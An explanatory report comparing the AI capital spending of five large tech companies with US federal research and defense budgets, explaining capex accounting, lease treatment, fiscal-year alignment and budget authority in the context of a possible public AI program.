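# AI Capital Spending by Big Tech Compared with US Federal Research and Defense Budgets

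## What is being compared and why it matters for a public AI program

Between July and September 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, invested more than the US government's entire research and development budget for fiscal year 2024. The four companies put a little over $210 billion into data centers, chips and other long-lasting equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which adds up the companies' reports, puts the increase from the same quarter of 2025 at 84 percent. The federal research and development budget, which runs from medical research to missile prototypes, was $202.3 billion in fiscal year 2024. That is the latest year for which the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) gives an actual figure; the estimate for 2025 is lower, at $192.2 billion.

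Much of the companies' spending goes to data centers full of specialized chips, which developers use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models and run them for customers. The companies attribute the growth in their spending to AI, but the research group Epoch AI notes that they do not publish the exact share that goes to it.

### The question for a public program

Several groups have urged the federal government to build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), or at least to lead a national effort to build it. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. Its goal would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Two months later, the Special Competitive Studies Project's memo *Big Ideas to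 Ensure America Wins the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Competition* (2025) supported government "moonshot" programs with the same aim. An essay in Lawfare rejected the Manhattan Project as too narrow a model and preferred the broader Apollo program.

The government has since launched the Genesis Mission, which aims to join the seventeen national laboratories, their supercomputers and their data into one AI platform for science. The Department of Energy has led it since November 2025, under an executive order that compares its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. An article published by the Alexander Hamilton Society objects that the mission is a platform for government laboratories, with no mechanism for bringing in the private companies that are scaling up the technology.

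A federal AI program would start behind companies that already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and it would need the same chips, power and engineers. The Manhattan Project had no such competition, because no private company was building an atomic bomb in 1943. At its peak the project cost 0.4 percent of gross domestic product, according to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*. That comparison can make a federal AI program look easy to fund, but it is unclear whether Congress could appropriate enough to match private spending or whether the government would be a minor participant in the field it had set out to lead.

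The answer affects what kind of program makes sense. *USG Role in Advanced AI Development* reports on a workshop whose participants estimated how likely a US government-led project was to build and acquire the first AI system to reach an advanced threshold called AIR-10, assuming that someone in the US built it by 2035. Their average estimate was 34 percent. Of that, a government-led consortium accounted for 14 percentage points, a single private contractor for 9, a government laboratory for 4, a nationalized company for 4, and legal compulsion of a private company for 3. The participants were very unsure (their average 90 percent interval ran from 11 to 61 percent), so the exact split deserves little weight. Still, they evidently did not expect the government to do this alone in its own laboratories.

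The federal government could also take stakes in the companies instead of competing with them. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) describes one bill that would transfer company equity to a public fund and give the government voting rights and board seats. This approach has its own legal problems, but it would not require Congress to pay for separate government data centers.

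### The five companies and the developers that rent from them

The comparison covers Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. The industry calls such firms hyperscalers because they build and run very large data centers. All except Meta rent computing to other businesses. Alphabet also develops the Gemini series of frontier models, and Meta needs its data centers for products such as its Muse agent, which is expensive to run.

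OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading frontier developers, depend heavily on capacity leased from these companies, which is recorded on the owners' balance sheets. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

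Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing identify some of those companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments that Anthropic owes even if it leaves the capacity idle: $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. The contracts run for seven to ten years, so the total overstates the commitment when set beside an annual budget. Spreading each contract evenly over its term gives about $34 billion a year.

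OpenAI has made no comparable public filing, and its figures are less certain. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts about $300 billion of OpenAI contracts with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. It takes the contracts at face value, though some of the sums are only upper limits. Contracts of that size need financing before construction can start, and Dina's *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (2026) reports Oracle's assurance that its financing is in place. Microsoft is both OpenAI's largest supplier of computing and one of its investors. Payments to Microsoft made up about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue, the direct cost of serving customers, in the accounts examined in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

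The five companies do not supply all the computing that AI developers use. Anthropic has a deal with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), and it has begun leasing sites for its own data centers. OpenAI also rents from smaller firms, including TensorWave, with which it has a six-year contract for 457 megawatts of capacity (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). By November 2026, Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*). The guaranteed minimums to Google, Amazon and Microsoft are less than a third of that.

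Not everything the five companies build serves frontier AI. Fitzgerald attributes $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion third-quarter investment to its cloud division, and much of what that division sells is ordinary storage and computing. The five companies' total investment is therefore a rough proxy for frontier AI investment, since it includes investment for other purposes and misses some for frontier AI.

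Anthropic's position also suggests the risk a federal program would take by renting its computing capacity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and competitors at once, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs," as Forlini reports. A government agency would have more leverage than a startup, but it would still need the same scarce machines from the same few companies.

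### What the companies' figures measure

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends in a given period on assets that last several years. Operating costs are day-to-day expenses, such as electricity and wages. Suppose a company pays $60 million for servers that it expects to use for six years, the life that Alphabet generally assigns to its servers and networking equipment. The full $60 million counts as capex when the company pays, but it reduces profits by $10 million a year over the six years, through a charge called depreciation. The power bill for those servers is an operating cost, not capex.

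When an AI developer rents computing power from a hyperscaler, the hyperscaler records the hardware as capex and the developer records the rent as an operating expense. Anthropic's computing bill was $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and a large part of that money paid for hardware that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had already recorded as capex. Adding the developers' computing bills to the hyperscalers' capex therefore counts some of the hardware twice.

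A finance lease is a long lease that accounting rules treat much like a purchase paid for over time. A company that leases a $1 billion data center this way records a new asset and a new debt, even if it has paid almost nothing yet. Microsoft includes new finance leases in the capex it announces, while Alphabet and Oracle leave them out. This is one reason two careful tallies of the same companies can disagree.

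People often confuse capex with research and development expense, which companies report separately and which consists largely of pay for researchers and engineers. When a team trains a new model, the company records the team's salaries as research expense immediately. It records the chips the team uses as capex when it buys them, and their cost enters research expense gradually, as depreciation. A company can therefore double its capex in a year while its research expense rises far less.

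This distinction affects the figures at the start because the federal research budget resembles research expense more than capex. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal R&D Funding, by Budget Function* (2026) puts the 2024 total at $199.3 billion, slightly lower than the Congressional Research Service does. Of that, $182.4 billion went to research and development work and $16.9 billion to facilities and major equipment, the nearest federal equivalent of a data center. The headline comparison therefore shows the size of the sums involved, but it isn't evidence that Amazon does more research than the National Institutes of Health.

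### How federal money works

Budget authority is legal permission for an agency to commit money. Outlays are the payments that follow, sometimes years later. If Congress gave an agency $10 billion in 2027 for a computing center, its 2027 budget authority would be $10 billion. But the agency might sign the construction contract that year and the chip contract the next, and pay the builders as they finished each hall, so its 2027 outlays would be perhaps $1 billion. Congress gives the Pentagon, for example, two years to commit its research, development, test and evaluation money, so part of a 2023 appropriation can appear in the record for 2024.

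Company capex is closer to outlays, since most of it is cash already paid. Purchase commitments are the nearest company counterpart to money that an agency has committed but not yet spent, and Alphabet alone reported $924 billion of them at the end of September 2026. Most headlines compare capex with budget authority, which means they compare what companies have paid with what agencies may promise to pay.

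Federal money also differs in the kind of law that provides it. Congress sets discretionary funding each year in appropriations acts, while mandatory funding comes from other laws and does not depend on that annual process. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the National Science Foundation's request for fiscal year 2027 includes $4.0 billion in discretionary money for its regular work and $900 million in mandatory money for a new Antarctic research ship.

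The split between discretionary and mandatory money is far larger for defense. GovWin's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* (2026) divides the request of about $1.5 trillion into $1.1 trillion of discretionary and $350 billion of mandatory money. Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) puts the mandatory part at more than $400 billion. By either figure, roughly a quarter of the defense request depends on Congress passing legislation other than the usual appropriations bills.

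The funding would likely go through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget laws by simple majority. Most other bills need 60 of its 100 votes to get past a filibuster. The president's request for fiscal year 2026 depended heavily on reconciliation. It would have raised Pentagon research funding by $21.0 billion, or 23 percent, but only by counting $37.1 billion from the reconciliation act of 2025. Without that money, the funding would have fallen by $16.1 billion.

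These are requests, and Congress often enacts different amounts. CBS News' *Trump's 2027 budget asks Congress for $1.5 trillion in defense spending* notes that final levels can differ substantially from a president's proposal. For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave all five of the largest research agencies more than the White House had requested, and gave the National Science Foundation more than twice the requested amount. The 2027 request again combines research cuts with a record defense budget, and CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* reports that some appropriators are again resisting the cuts. Comparing one year's request with another year's enacted budget can show a rise or fall that never happened.

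Finally, the government and the companies use different fiscal years. The federal fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal year 2027 began on October 1, 2026. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta use the calendar year, while Microsoft's year ends in June and Oracle's in May. July to September 2026 was therefore the third quarter for Alphabet, the first quarter of fiscal 2027 for Microsoft and the last quarter of fiscal 2026 for the government. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports Microsoft's $45.2 billion of capex for those months as "first-quarter" spending, which could be mistaken for spending from January to March. Oracle's quarters don't line up with any of the others, so Epoch AI assigns each one to the calendar quarter it overlaps most, and September to November 2025 counts as the fourth quarter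 of 2025.

### The steps of the comparison

1. Add up each side separately. For the companies this means choosing one definition of capex and applying it to all five. For the government it means deciding which research and defense accounts to include, and keeping requests apart from enacted law.

2. Put the two sums on one scale: the same twelve months, and as far as possible the same kind of spending.

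3. Project company spending forward. A program that Congress approved in 2027 would need time to sign contracts and build, and by then its rivals would have moved on.

4. Decide what the program must match. The whole investment of the five companies is one candidate, and the computing that a single frontier developer uses is a much smaller one. Most of the disagreement about whether a public program is affordable starts here, because Anthropic's guaranteed payments to its three cloud suppliers average about $34 billion a year, while four hyperscalers invested six times that in one quarter.

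5. Test the resulting sum against what Congress can do, given what the government already spends on AI computing, the size of the accounts that would have to hold the money, and the votes that each kind of funding needs.

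## How to add up what the five companies invest

The five companies invested about $452 billion in 2025 and about $579 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Other totals for the same companies differ by tens of billions of dollars, mostly because of leases and mismatched fiscal years. In a July 2026 article, the financial data company FactSet (2026) put the total at more than $690 billion for the companies' 2026 fiscal years and close to $800 billion for calendar 2026. The lower total counts only cash spending, over fiscal years that began as early as June 2025. The higher total is based on the companies' own forecasts and includes finance leases and customers' advance payments for equipment.

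### From company filings to a calendar year

The count starts with the quarterly and annual reports that each company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The cash flow statement in each report has a line for cash paid for property and equipment, which is the easiest published figure to compare across the five companies. Epoch AI found that four of the companies label this line as payments for property, plant and equipment in the machine-readable versions of their filings. Amazon, the largest spender, uses "productive assets" instead, so a search for the usual label would miss it.

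Some reports give only a running total for the fiscal year, so the latest quarter's figure is the new total minus the previous one. Oracle (2026) spent $55.7 billion in fiscal 2026, including $39.2 billion in the first nine months, which leaves $16.5 billion for the last quarter. Poleg's *Hyperscaler capital expenditure, quarterly* uses the same subtraction in its cash-only count of the five companies' spending. Poleg adds each new quarter only after all five have reported, because a missing company would look like a fall in spending.

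Cash payments lag behind deliveries, so a total based on cash spending leaves out equipment until the company pays for it. At the end of 2025, Amazon had acquired more than $10 billion of infrastructure that it had not yet paid for, according to *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, the annual review on Fitzgerald's website, Platformonomics.

The next decision is whether to add new finance leases. A count of cash spending shows how much the companies paid in a given year, and adding the leases shows how much capacity they acquired, which is closer to what a federal program would have to match. Epoch AI adds each lease at its full value when it begins. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet publish the amount of their new leases. Meta and Oracle don't, so Epoch AI estimates theirs from the leased assets on their balance sheets and warns that the estimates may be too low. It has no lease figure for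 Alphabet before 2024, though Alphabet described its finance lease costs for 2022 and 2023 as "not material."

The next step is to align the companies' fiscal years with the calendar year. Microsoft's quarters coincide with calendar quarters, so its calendar 2025 is the second half of its 2025 fiscal year plus the first half of its 2026 fiscal year. For Oracle, Epoch AI's rule of greatest overlap uses the twelve months from December 2024 to November 2025 as 2025. Oracle spent $35.5 billion in those months. Using its 2026 fiscal year, which began in June 2025, would give $55.7 billion and overstate the year by 57 percent.

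A company's guidance belongs in its own column because it is a forecast and often follows a different definition from the figures the company later reports.

### What each company calls capex

The figures that the companies announce on their earnings calls can't simply be added up, because the companies calculate them differently. Alphabet and Oracle count only cash payments. Microsoft also counts equipment it has received but not yet paid for and the full value of new finance leases. Meta counts neither, but it adds the principal it repays each year on its existing finance leases. Amazon gives its guidance in cash terms, and Fitzgerald adds Amazon's finance leases separately.

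If each company signed a ten-year finance lease worth $1 billion, Microsoft would add $1 billion to its capex on the day the lease began, Meta would add roughly $100 million a year for ten years, and Alphabet and Oracle would add nothing. Adding new leases to Meta's announced figure would therefore count the same buildings twice, once when each lease began and again as Meta repaid it. Epoch AI avoids this by starting from the cash flow statement instead of the announced figure.

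### Microsoft in 2025, with and without leases

Whether to count finance leases affects Microsoft's figure most, because Microsoft relies on them more than the other four companies do. Platformonomics puts Microsoft's 2025 capex at $118 billion, including $29 billion of finance leases. Excluding those leases lowers Microsoft's figure to $89 billion and the five-company total from $452 billion to $423 billion, a drop of about 6 percent.

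The $89 billion is still more than Microsoft paid in cash. For July to September 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced capex of $34.9 billion, of which $11.1 billion was finance leases. It paid $19.4 billion in cash. The remaining $4.4 billion was mostly equipment that Microsoft had received but not yet paid for. The next quarter, it announced $37.5 billion, including $6.7 billion of finance leases, and paid $29.9 billion in cash, so the remainder was only $0.9 billion. Over the two quarters, Microsoft paid $49.3 billion in cash and announced $72.4 billion of capex.

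By 2026 the remainder had turned slightly negative, as happens when a company pays off earlier deliveries faster than it receives new ones on credit. The last column of this table uses Epoch AI's method.

| Microsoft, $ billion | Announced capex | New finance leases | Cash paid | Cash plus new leases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 34.9 | 11.1 | 19.4 | 30.5 |
| October–December 2025 | 37.5 | 6.7 | 29.9 | 36.6 |
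| April–June 2026 | 41.0 | 5.6 | 35.8 | 41.4 |
| July–September 2026 | 45.2 | 7.4 | 39.4 | 46.8 |

The choice of measure affects growth rates even more than totals. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, Microsoft's announced capex grew by 30 percent, its cash payments by 103 percent, and cash plus new leases by 53 percent. Cash payments were unusually low in the 2025 quarter because leases and unpaid deliveries made up almost half of the capex. An analyst who compared a cash figure for one year with an announced figure for the next would get a misleading growth rate.

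Leaving out leases also skews the total toward chips and servers. Microsoft's finance leases are mainly for large data center sites, so a total without them misses many of the buildings that house this equipment.

In July 2026, Microsoft raised its estimate of how long its data centers will last from 15 years to 25, which makes its capex figures harder to compare over time (Microsoft, 2026). Accounting rules generally treat a lease as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's useful life, among other tests. A 15-year lease covers the whole life of a building expected to last 15 years, but only 60 percent of the life of one expected to last 25. The same contract can therefore become an operating lease, an ordinary rental that Microsoft doesn't count as capex. Because of this change, Microsoft lowered its capex forecast for 2026 from $190 billion to about $175 billion, even though its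 investment plans stayed the same.

Fitzgerald wants Microsoft to publish the reclassified amount each quarter. Without that number, Microsoft's announced capex from July 2026 onward is not quite comparable with earlier figures.

### The annual totals

This table gives investment by calendar year in billions of dollars, with Oracle's quarters shifted by a month as described above. The last column is guidance as of the end of October 2026.

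| $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–September 2026 | Guidance for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 53 | 84 | 135 | 179 | about 220 (cash only) |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 92 | 132 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 86 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | 118 | about 170 |
| Four companies | 155 | 251 | 416 | 515 | 720–740 |
| Oracle | 7 | 11 | 35 | 64 | none for the calendar year |
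| Five companies | 162 | 262 | 452 | 579 | |

Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding. The rows also differ in what they include. Microsoft's row is its announced capex, Meta's includes principal repayments, Amazon's actual figures include finance leases, and Alphabet's and Oracle's are cash only. Applying Epoch AI's method strictly would change individual rows more than the total. Epoch AI describes the five companies' 2025 investment as nearly half a trillion dollars, which is consistent with the $452 billion here.

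The figures for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta come from Fitzgerald's compilation of the companies' reports. Most of the 2023 and 2024 figures are calculated backward from the growth rates in Platformonomics. Alphabet's $91.5 billion in 2025 was 74 percent more than in 2024, so the 2024 figure was about $52.6 billion. That was 63 percent more than in 2023, which gives $32.3 billion for 2023. The same calculation for all four companies gives a 2024 total of $251.1 billion, close to the published $251 billion. Amazon's 2023 figure is the four-company total of $155 billion minus the other three companies' figures, and it could be off by about $1 billion.

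Microsoft's own figure for the latest quarter allows another check. Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) gives capex of $45.2 billion for July to September. Adding Fitzgerald's figures for the other three companies brings the sum to $210.2 billion, which matches his total.

Oracle's figures come from its own results. Oracle (2026) publishes capex for the four quarters ending in each quarter, which gives $10.7 billion for the year to November 2024 and $35.5 billion for the year to November 2025. The series doesn't reach back to 2023, but Oracle also gives growth rates for its cash flows, and these are enough to work out the missing year:

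- Cash from operations was $20.3 billion in the year to November 2024, up 19 percent, so it was about $17.0 billion a year earlier.
- Free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) was $9.5 billion, down 6 percent, so it was about $10.2 billion a year earlier.
- The difference between the two earlier figures is capex of about $6.9 billion.

Platformonomics leaves Oracle out because Oracle spends so much less than the other four. That was reasonable in 2023, when Oracle accounted for about 4 percent of the five companies' investment. In the first nine months of 2026, its share was 11 percent. It spent $28.5 billion from June to August, more than three times what it spent in the same months of 2025.

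Oracle also publishes a lower figure, net cash outlay, which subtracts customers' advance payments for equipment and adjusts for some short-term financing. It was $18.0 billion for June to August 2026. The gross figure suits this comparison better because the equipment exists no matter who provided the money, and a federal program would need the same equipment.

### What every version misses

All of these counts leave out operating leases. Epoch AI excludes them because including them is less standard and the data are less detailed, and it acknowledges that this understates the companies' total investment. Such leases can grow quickly. Oracle, for example, had $13.1 billion of assets under operating leases on its balance sheet in May 2025 and $34.0 billion in August 2026.

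Leases that the companies have signed but that have not yet begun are far larger. FactSet puts the five companies' lease-related commitments outside their balance sheets at about $820 billion. Alphabet alone had $152 billion of such leases and similar obligations at the end of September 2026. These sums cover many years of payments, so they can't be added directly to a year's capex. Oracle's leases run for 15 to 19 years. If the full $820 billion were spread over that long, payments would average $43 billion to $55 billion a year. This is a rough guide, since the other companies' terms may differ and lease payments cover interest and the owner's profit as well as the building.

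Companies can also place a project in a separate entity. Meta's Louisiana data center project, Hyperion, belongs to a company created for it. Meta contributed assets and owns 20 percent of the $27 billion project, and outside investors own the rest. Meta has committed to lease the data centers, will record the payments as operating costs, and has guaranteed the investors' returns if it doesn't renew the lease. Meta keeps the project off its balance sheet because it says it doesn't control the entity, though Platformonomics reports that Meta's auditor did not entirely agree.

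By October 2026 Meta had a similar arrangement in Texas, and the two projects together were expected to cost $41 billion. Meta's 20 percent share is about $8 billion, and Fitzgerald isn't sure whether even that will appear in Meta's capex. The other $33 billion won't appear there. It would add a lot to Meta's row in a single year, but construction will spread it over several. Meta's lease payments don't start until 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana.

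Some of Oracle's customers buy their own AI chips and install them in Oracle's data centers. Oracle doesn't pay for these chips, so its capex excludes them. Its capex does include equipment that customers paid for in advance. Together, the customers' chips and the prepaid equipment account for $75 billion of Oracle's large AI contracts, but Oracle doesn't say how much belongs to each.

These omissions all make the totals understate new computing capacity. But the totals also include about $38 billion that Amazon invested outside its cloud division in 2025, mostly in its retail business. Platformonomics calls overlooking this spending the most common error in analyses of Amazon.

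### Guidance for 2026 and its revisions

At the start of 2026, the four largest companies planned to invest at least $640 billion. By October, their plans totaled between $720 billion and $740 billion.

| Guidance for 2026, $ billion | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
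| Microsoft | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 190 | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 695–725 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Much of the apparent increase comes from Microsoft. It gave no figure for the calendar year in January, so Fitzgerald used an estimate of at least $140 billion. In April, Microsoft published a forecast of $190 billion. Replacing the estimate with this forecast added $50 billion to the total, although Microsoft had no earlier forecast to raise. The other three companies' guidance is a better measure of how much plans changed. Its combined midpoint rose 11 percent, from $505 billion in January to $560 billion in October.

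Microsoft cut its forecast by $20 billion after April. The change in lease accounting made up $15 billion of that, and Microsoft cut the other $5 billion in October because some capacity from outside suppliers arrived late. Neither cut shows that Microsoft plans to invest less. It had expected capex of more than $50 billion for July to September and recorded $45.2 billion. Microsoft records a finance lease at full value on the day the lease begins, so a delay of a few weeks can move billions of dollars from one quarter to the next. Under the lease definition Microsoft used in April, the October range for the four companies would be $735 billion to $755 billion.

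A higher spending forecast doesn't always mean more computing capacity. Amazon raised its forecast by $20 billion in July because memory chips had become more expensive. Alphabet attributed its July increase to capacity arriving sooner than planned.

Subtracting spending to date from full-year guidance gives a rough forecast for the last quarter, but only when both use the same definition. Alphabet's figures do, and they leave $63 billion to $73 billion, well above the $51.4 billion it spent in the third quarter. Amazon's leave about $41 billion, roughly half of what it invested in the third quarter, partly because its guidance covers only cash while its year-to-date figure includes finance leases. Amazon's 2026 total will therefore probably end above $220 billion under the definition used in the table of annual totals.

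Oracle forecasts capex by fiscal year. In March 2026, it still expected to spend $50 billion in the year ending in May. Oracle says its managers forecast capex as net cash outlay, and by that measure it spent $47.7 billion, slightly less than forecast. Its reported capex was higher, at $55.7 billion, or 11 percent above the forecast.

Oracle had not reported on September to November 2026 by early December. If its capital spending in that quarter falls between the amounts for the previous two ($16.5 billion and $28.5 billion), Oracle's total for 2026 will be $80 billion to $92 billion. Adding this to the other companies' guidance gives roughly $800 billion to $830 billion for all five. FactSet's figure of close to $800 billion is at the bottom of that range, but FactSet published it shortly before the companies revised their guidance in July.

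### The growth rate and the $770 billion projection

Epoch AI estimates that the five companies' investment grew by 72 percent a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. It used eleven quarterly totals of cash spending plus new finance leases. It took the logarithm of each total and fitted a straight line through the results by least squares:

ln(investment) = a + b × time in years

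When investment grows at a constant rate, its natural logarithm rises in a straight line. If the slope of that line is b per year, the yearly growth rate is e^b − 1. With growth of 72 percent, b is about 0.54 and investment doubles roughly every 15 months. The 90 percent confidence interval for the growth rate is 66 to 78 percent, which corresponds to doubling times of about 16 to 14 months.

The interval is narrow because the eleven quarters lie close to the fitted line. It measures how precisely those quarters determine the past growth rate and does not account for changes in that rate. The five companies' total annual investment, which can be compared without any fitting, grew at similar rates of 62 percent in 2024 and 73 percent in 2025.

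Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* extended the trend by a year and projected $770 billion for 2026. It noted that companies and analysts expected slower growth. Company forecasts from early in the year total $690 billion, combining the $640 billion that the four largest companies planned in January with the $50 billion that Oracle forecast for its fiscal year.

The trend turned out to be the better forecast, though it was probably still too low. The five companies invested about $239 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The year's total would be $770 billion only if they invested $191 billion in the fourth quarter, a fifth less than in the third, but Alphabet's and Meta's guidance both imply sharp increases. A total of $800 billion to $830 billion would be 77 to 84 percent more than in 2025. In the third quarter alone, they invested about 95 percent more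 than a year before.

Higher prices account for part of that acceleration. FactSet expects the companies' spending on processors and servers to reach $380 billion in 2026, roughly double the 2025 level, and attributes some of the increase to more expensive components, especially memory. Epoch AI measures growth in dollars, so computing capacity may have grown less in 2026 than spending did.

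## How to add up federal research and defense budgets

The federal research and development total of $202.3 billion for fiscal year 2024 overlaps heavily with the defense budget. The Pentagon's research accounts held $148.1 billion that year, and the whole national defense budget was about $990 billion, so adding the three figures would count much of the money twice.

Each federal agency draws up its own research budget, often within accounts that also pay for other things, so no single account corresponds to the capex line in a company's cash flow statement. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (the budget office) collects the agencies' figures, and the Congressional Research Service publishes totals based on them.

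This table gives budget authority by fiscal year. A dash means that the series used for that row stops at the 2026 request.

| $ billion | FY2024 | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal research and development | 202.3 actual | 192.2 estimated | 181.4 requested | — |
| All Department of Energy (DOE) research | 20.7 actual | 19.9 estimated | 16.7 requested; 21.0 enacted (selected accounts) | — |
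| DOE Office of Science | about 8.2 enacted | 8.2 enacted | 8.4 enacted | 7.1 requested |
| Office of Science computing program | about 1.0 enacted | 1.0 enacted | 1.1 enacted | 1.1 requested |
| Military research accounts | 148.1 actual | 143.7 enacted | 143.2 requested; 148.6 enacted | 343.7 requested; 203 pending |
| Military basic and applied research | 10.2 actual | 8.9 actual | 7.9 requested; 9.5 enacted | 8.2 requested |
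| All national defense | about 990 actual | about 930 preliminary | about 1,055 enacted | about 1,500 requested |

The enacted 2026 figures for military research leave out reconciliation funding, while the 2026 defense total appears to include it. The $343.7 billion for 2027 includes mandatory funding that Congress has not approved.

The $21.0 billion enacted for DOE covers selected research-related accounts. Those accounts received $21.1 billion in 2025, so their funding fell by 0.4 percent, although the table seems to show a rise.

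The Office of Science figures come from the Council of Graduate Schools' *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026). The 2024 figures are inferred from the 2025 figures, because Congress funded most of the government at 2024 levels in 2025.

The defense totals for 2024 and 2025 are also inferences. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, part of the National Science Foundation, puts defense research at $105.7 billion in 2024, or 10.7 percent of all defense budget authority. Dividing the research figure by its share gives a total of about $990 billion. Buntz (2026) reports in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* that the 2027 request is $445 billion above the 2026 level, which implies a 2026 total of about $1,055 billion.

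The statistics center separately counts obligations, the commitments that agencies actually make, and put them at $186.1 billion for 2023, according to Traders Union's *U.S. federal R&D obligations edge higher, FY 2025 seen flat*. Obligations were 4 percent below the budget office's total in 2024 and 1 percent above its estimate for 2025, so the 2023 total by the budget office's measure was probably between $184 billion and $194 billion. The Pentagon accounted for about $86 billion of the 2023 obligations.

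### Which rows overlap

The computing program is part of DOE's Office of Science. Military basic and applied research is part of the military research accounts, which are part of the defense budget. Only about two-thirds of the money in those accounts also appears in the federal research total, because the budget office doesn't count the rest as research.

National defense also extends beyond the Pentagon. DOE maintains the country's nuclear weapons and develops naval reactors, and this defense work accounted for $6.7 billion of its research in 2024, about a third. Counting all DOE research as civilian would therefore misclassify some weapons research.

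The defense budget already includes defense research, so a combined total should add only the research outside defense. In the statistics center's figures for 2024, defense accounts for $105.7 billion of the $199.3 billion research total, which leaves $93.7 billion. Adding this to the defense budget gives about $1.08 trillion. Adding the full research total instead would give $1.19 trillion.

Some accounts put the 2027 defense request at $1.45 trillion and others at $1.5 trillion because they define national defense differently. The lower figure covers only the Pentagon, according to the Congressional Research Service. The higher one adds defense work at other agencies, chiefly DOE's nuclear weapons programs. A third figure, $1.07 trillion, is the discretionary money in the annual defense appropriations bill. That bill excludes military construction, which Congress funds separately.

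### What counts as military research

The Pentagon divides its research accounts into eight budget activities. They begin with basic research and end with upgrades to weapons that troops already use. Since fiscal 2017 the budget office has left out the last two, to match the National Science Foundation's data and international standards:

- Budget activity 7, operational system development, pays for upgrades to systems that are in the field or approved for full-rate production.
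- Budget activity 8 covers software pilot programs, including purchases of commercial software.

The two activities came to $51.4 billion in 2024. Subtracting them from the $148.1 billion in the accounts leaves $96.7 billion, the statistics center's figure for research and development within those accounts. The same exclusion explains nearly all of the 2025 gap between the budget office's figure of $91.9 billion for Pentagon research and the $143.7 billion in the accounts.

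The narrower measure is better for estimating how much research the government pays for. The full accounts are better for judging whether Congress could fit a new AI program into the defense budget, since the program would compete with weapons upgrades for the same money.

Small differences in coverage produce several figures that are easy to mix up. The $148.6 billion that Congress enacted for 2026 includes $2.7 billion from outside the main research title of the defense bill, mostly for military medicine. The research title alone had $145.9 billion. The Pentagon's own budget book, the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), puts the title at $144.9 billion. (Department of War is the administration's secondary name for the Department of Defense.)

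Those last two figures differ by exactly $1 billion, the total of round sums from five accounts: $140 million from the Army, $157 million from the Navy, $325 million from the Air Force, $140 million from the Space Force and $238 million from the defense-wide account. This pattern suggests Congress made a general reduction elsewhere in the act and the Pentagon spread it across the accounts.

The next table starts from the Pentagon's figures for the research title and leaves out what the budget office excludes. It also leaves out the operations and procurement money in the fund for Golden Dome, a planned missile defense system, because the Pentagon lists that whole fund under research.

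| $ billion | FY2025 actual | FY2026 enacted | FY2026 with reconciliation | FY2027 requested, discretionary | FY2027 requested, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research title | 143.3 | 144.9 | 210.4 | 218.8 | 343.7 |
| Late-stage development and software pilots | 52.3 | 51.0 | 70.8 | 89.0 | 134.7 |
| Golden Dome operations and procurement | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Research on the narrower definition | 91.0 | 93.9 | 138.0 | 129.8 | 205.7 |
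| Of which basic and applied research | 8.9 | 9.5 | 10.3 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The result for 2025 is within 1 percent of the budget office's $91.9 billion, so the method works reasonably well. Under the 2027 request, even without late-stage development, the Pentagon alone would have more research money than the entire federal government had in 2024.

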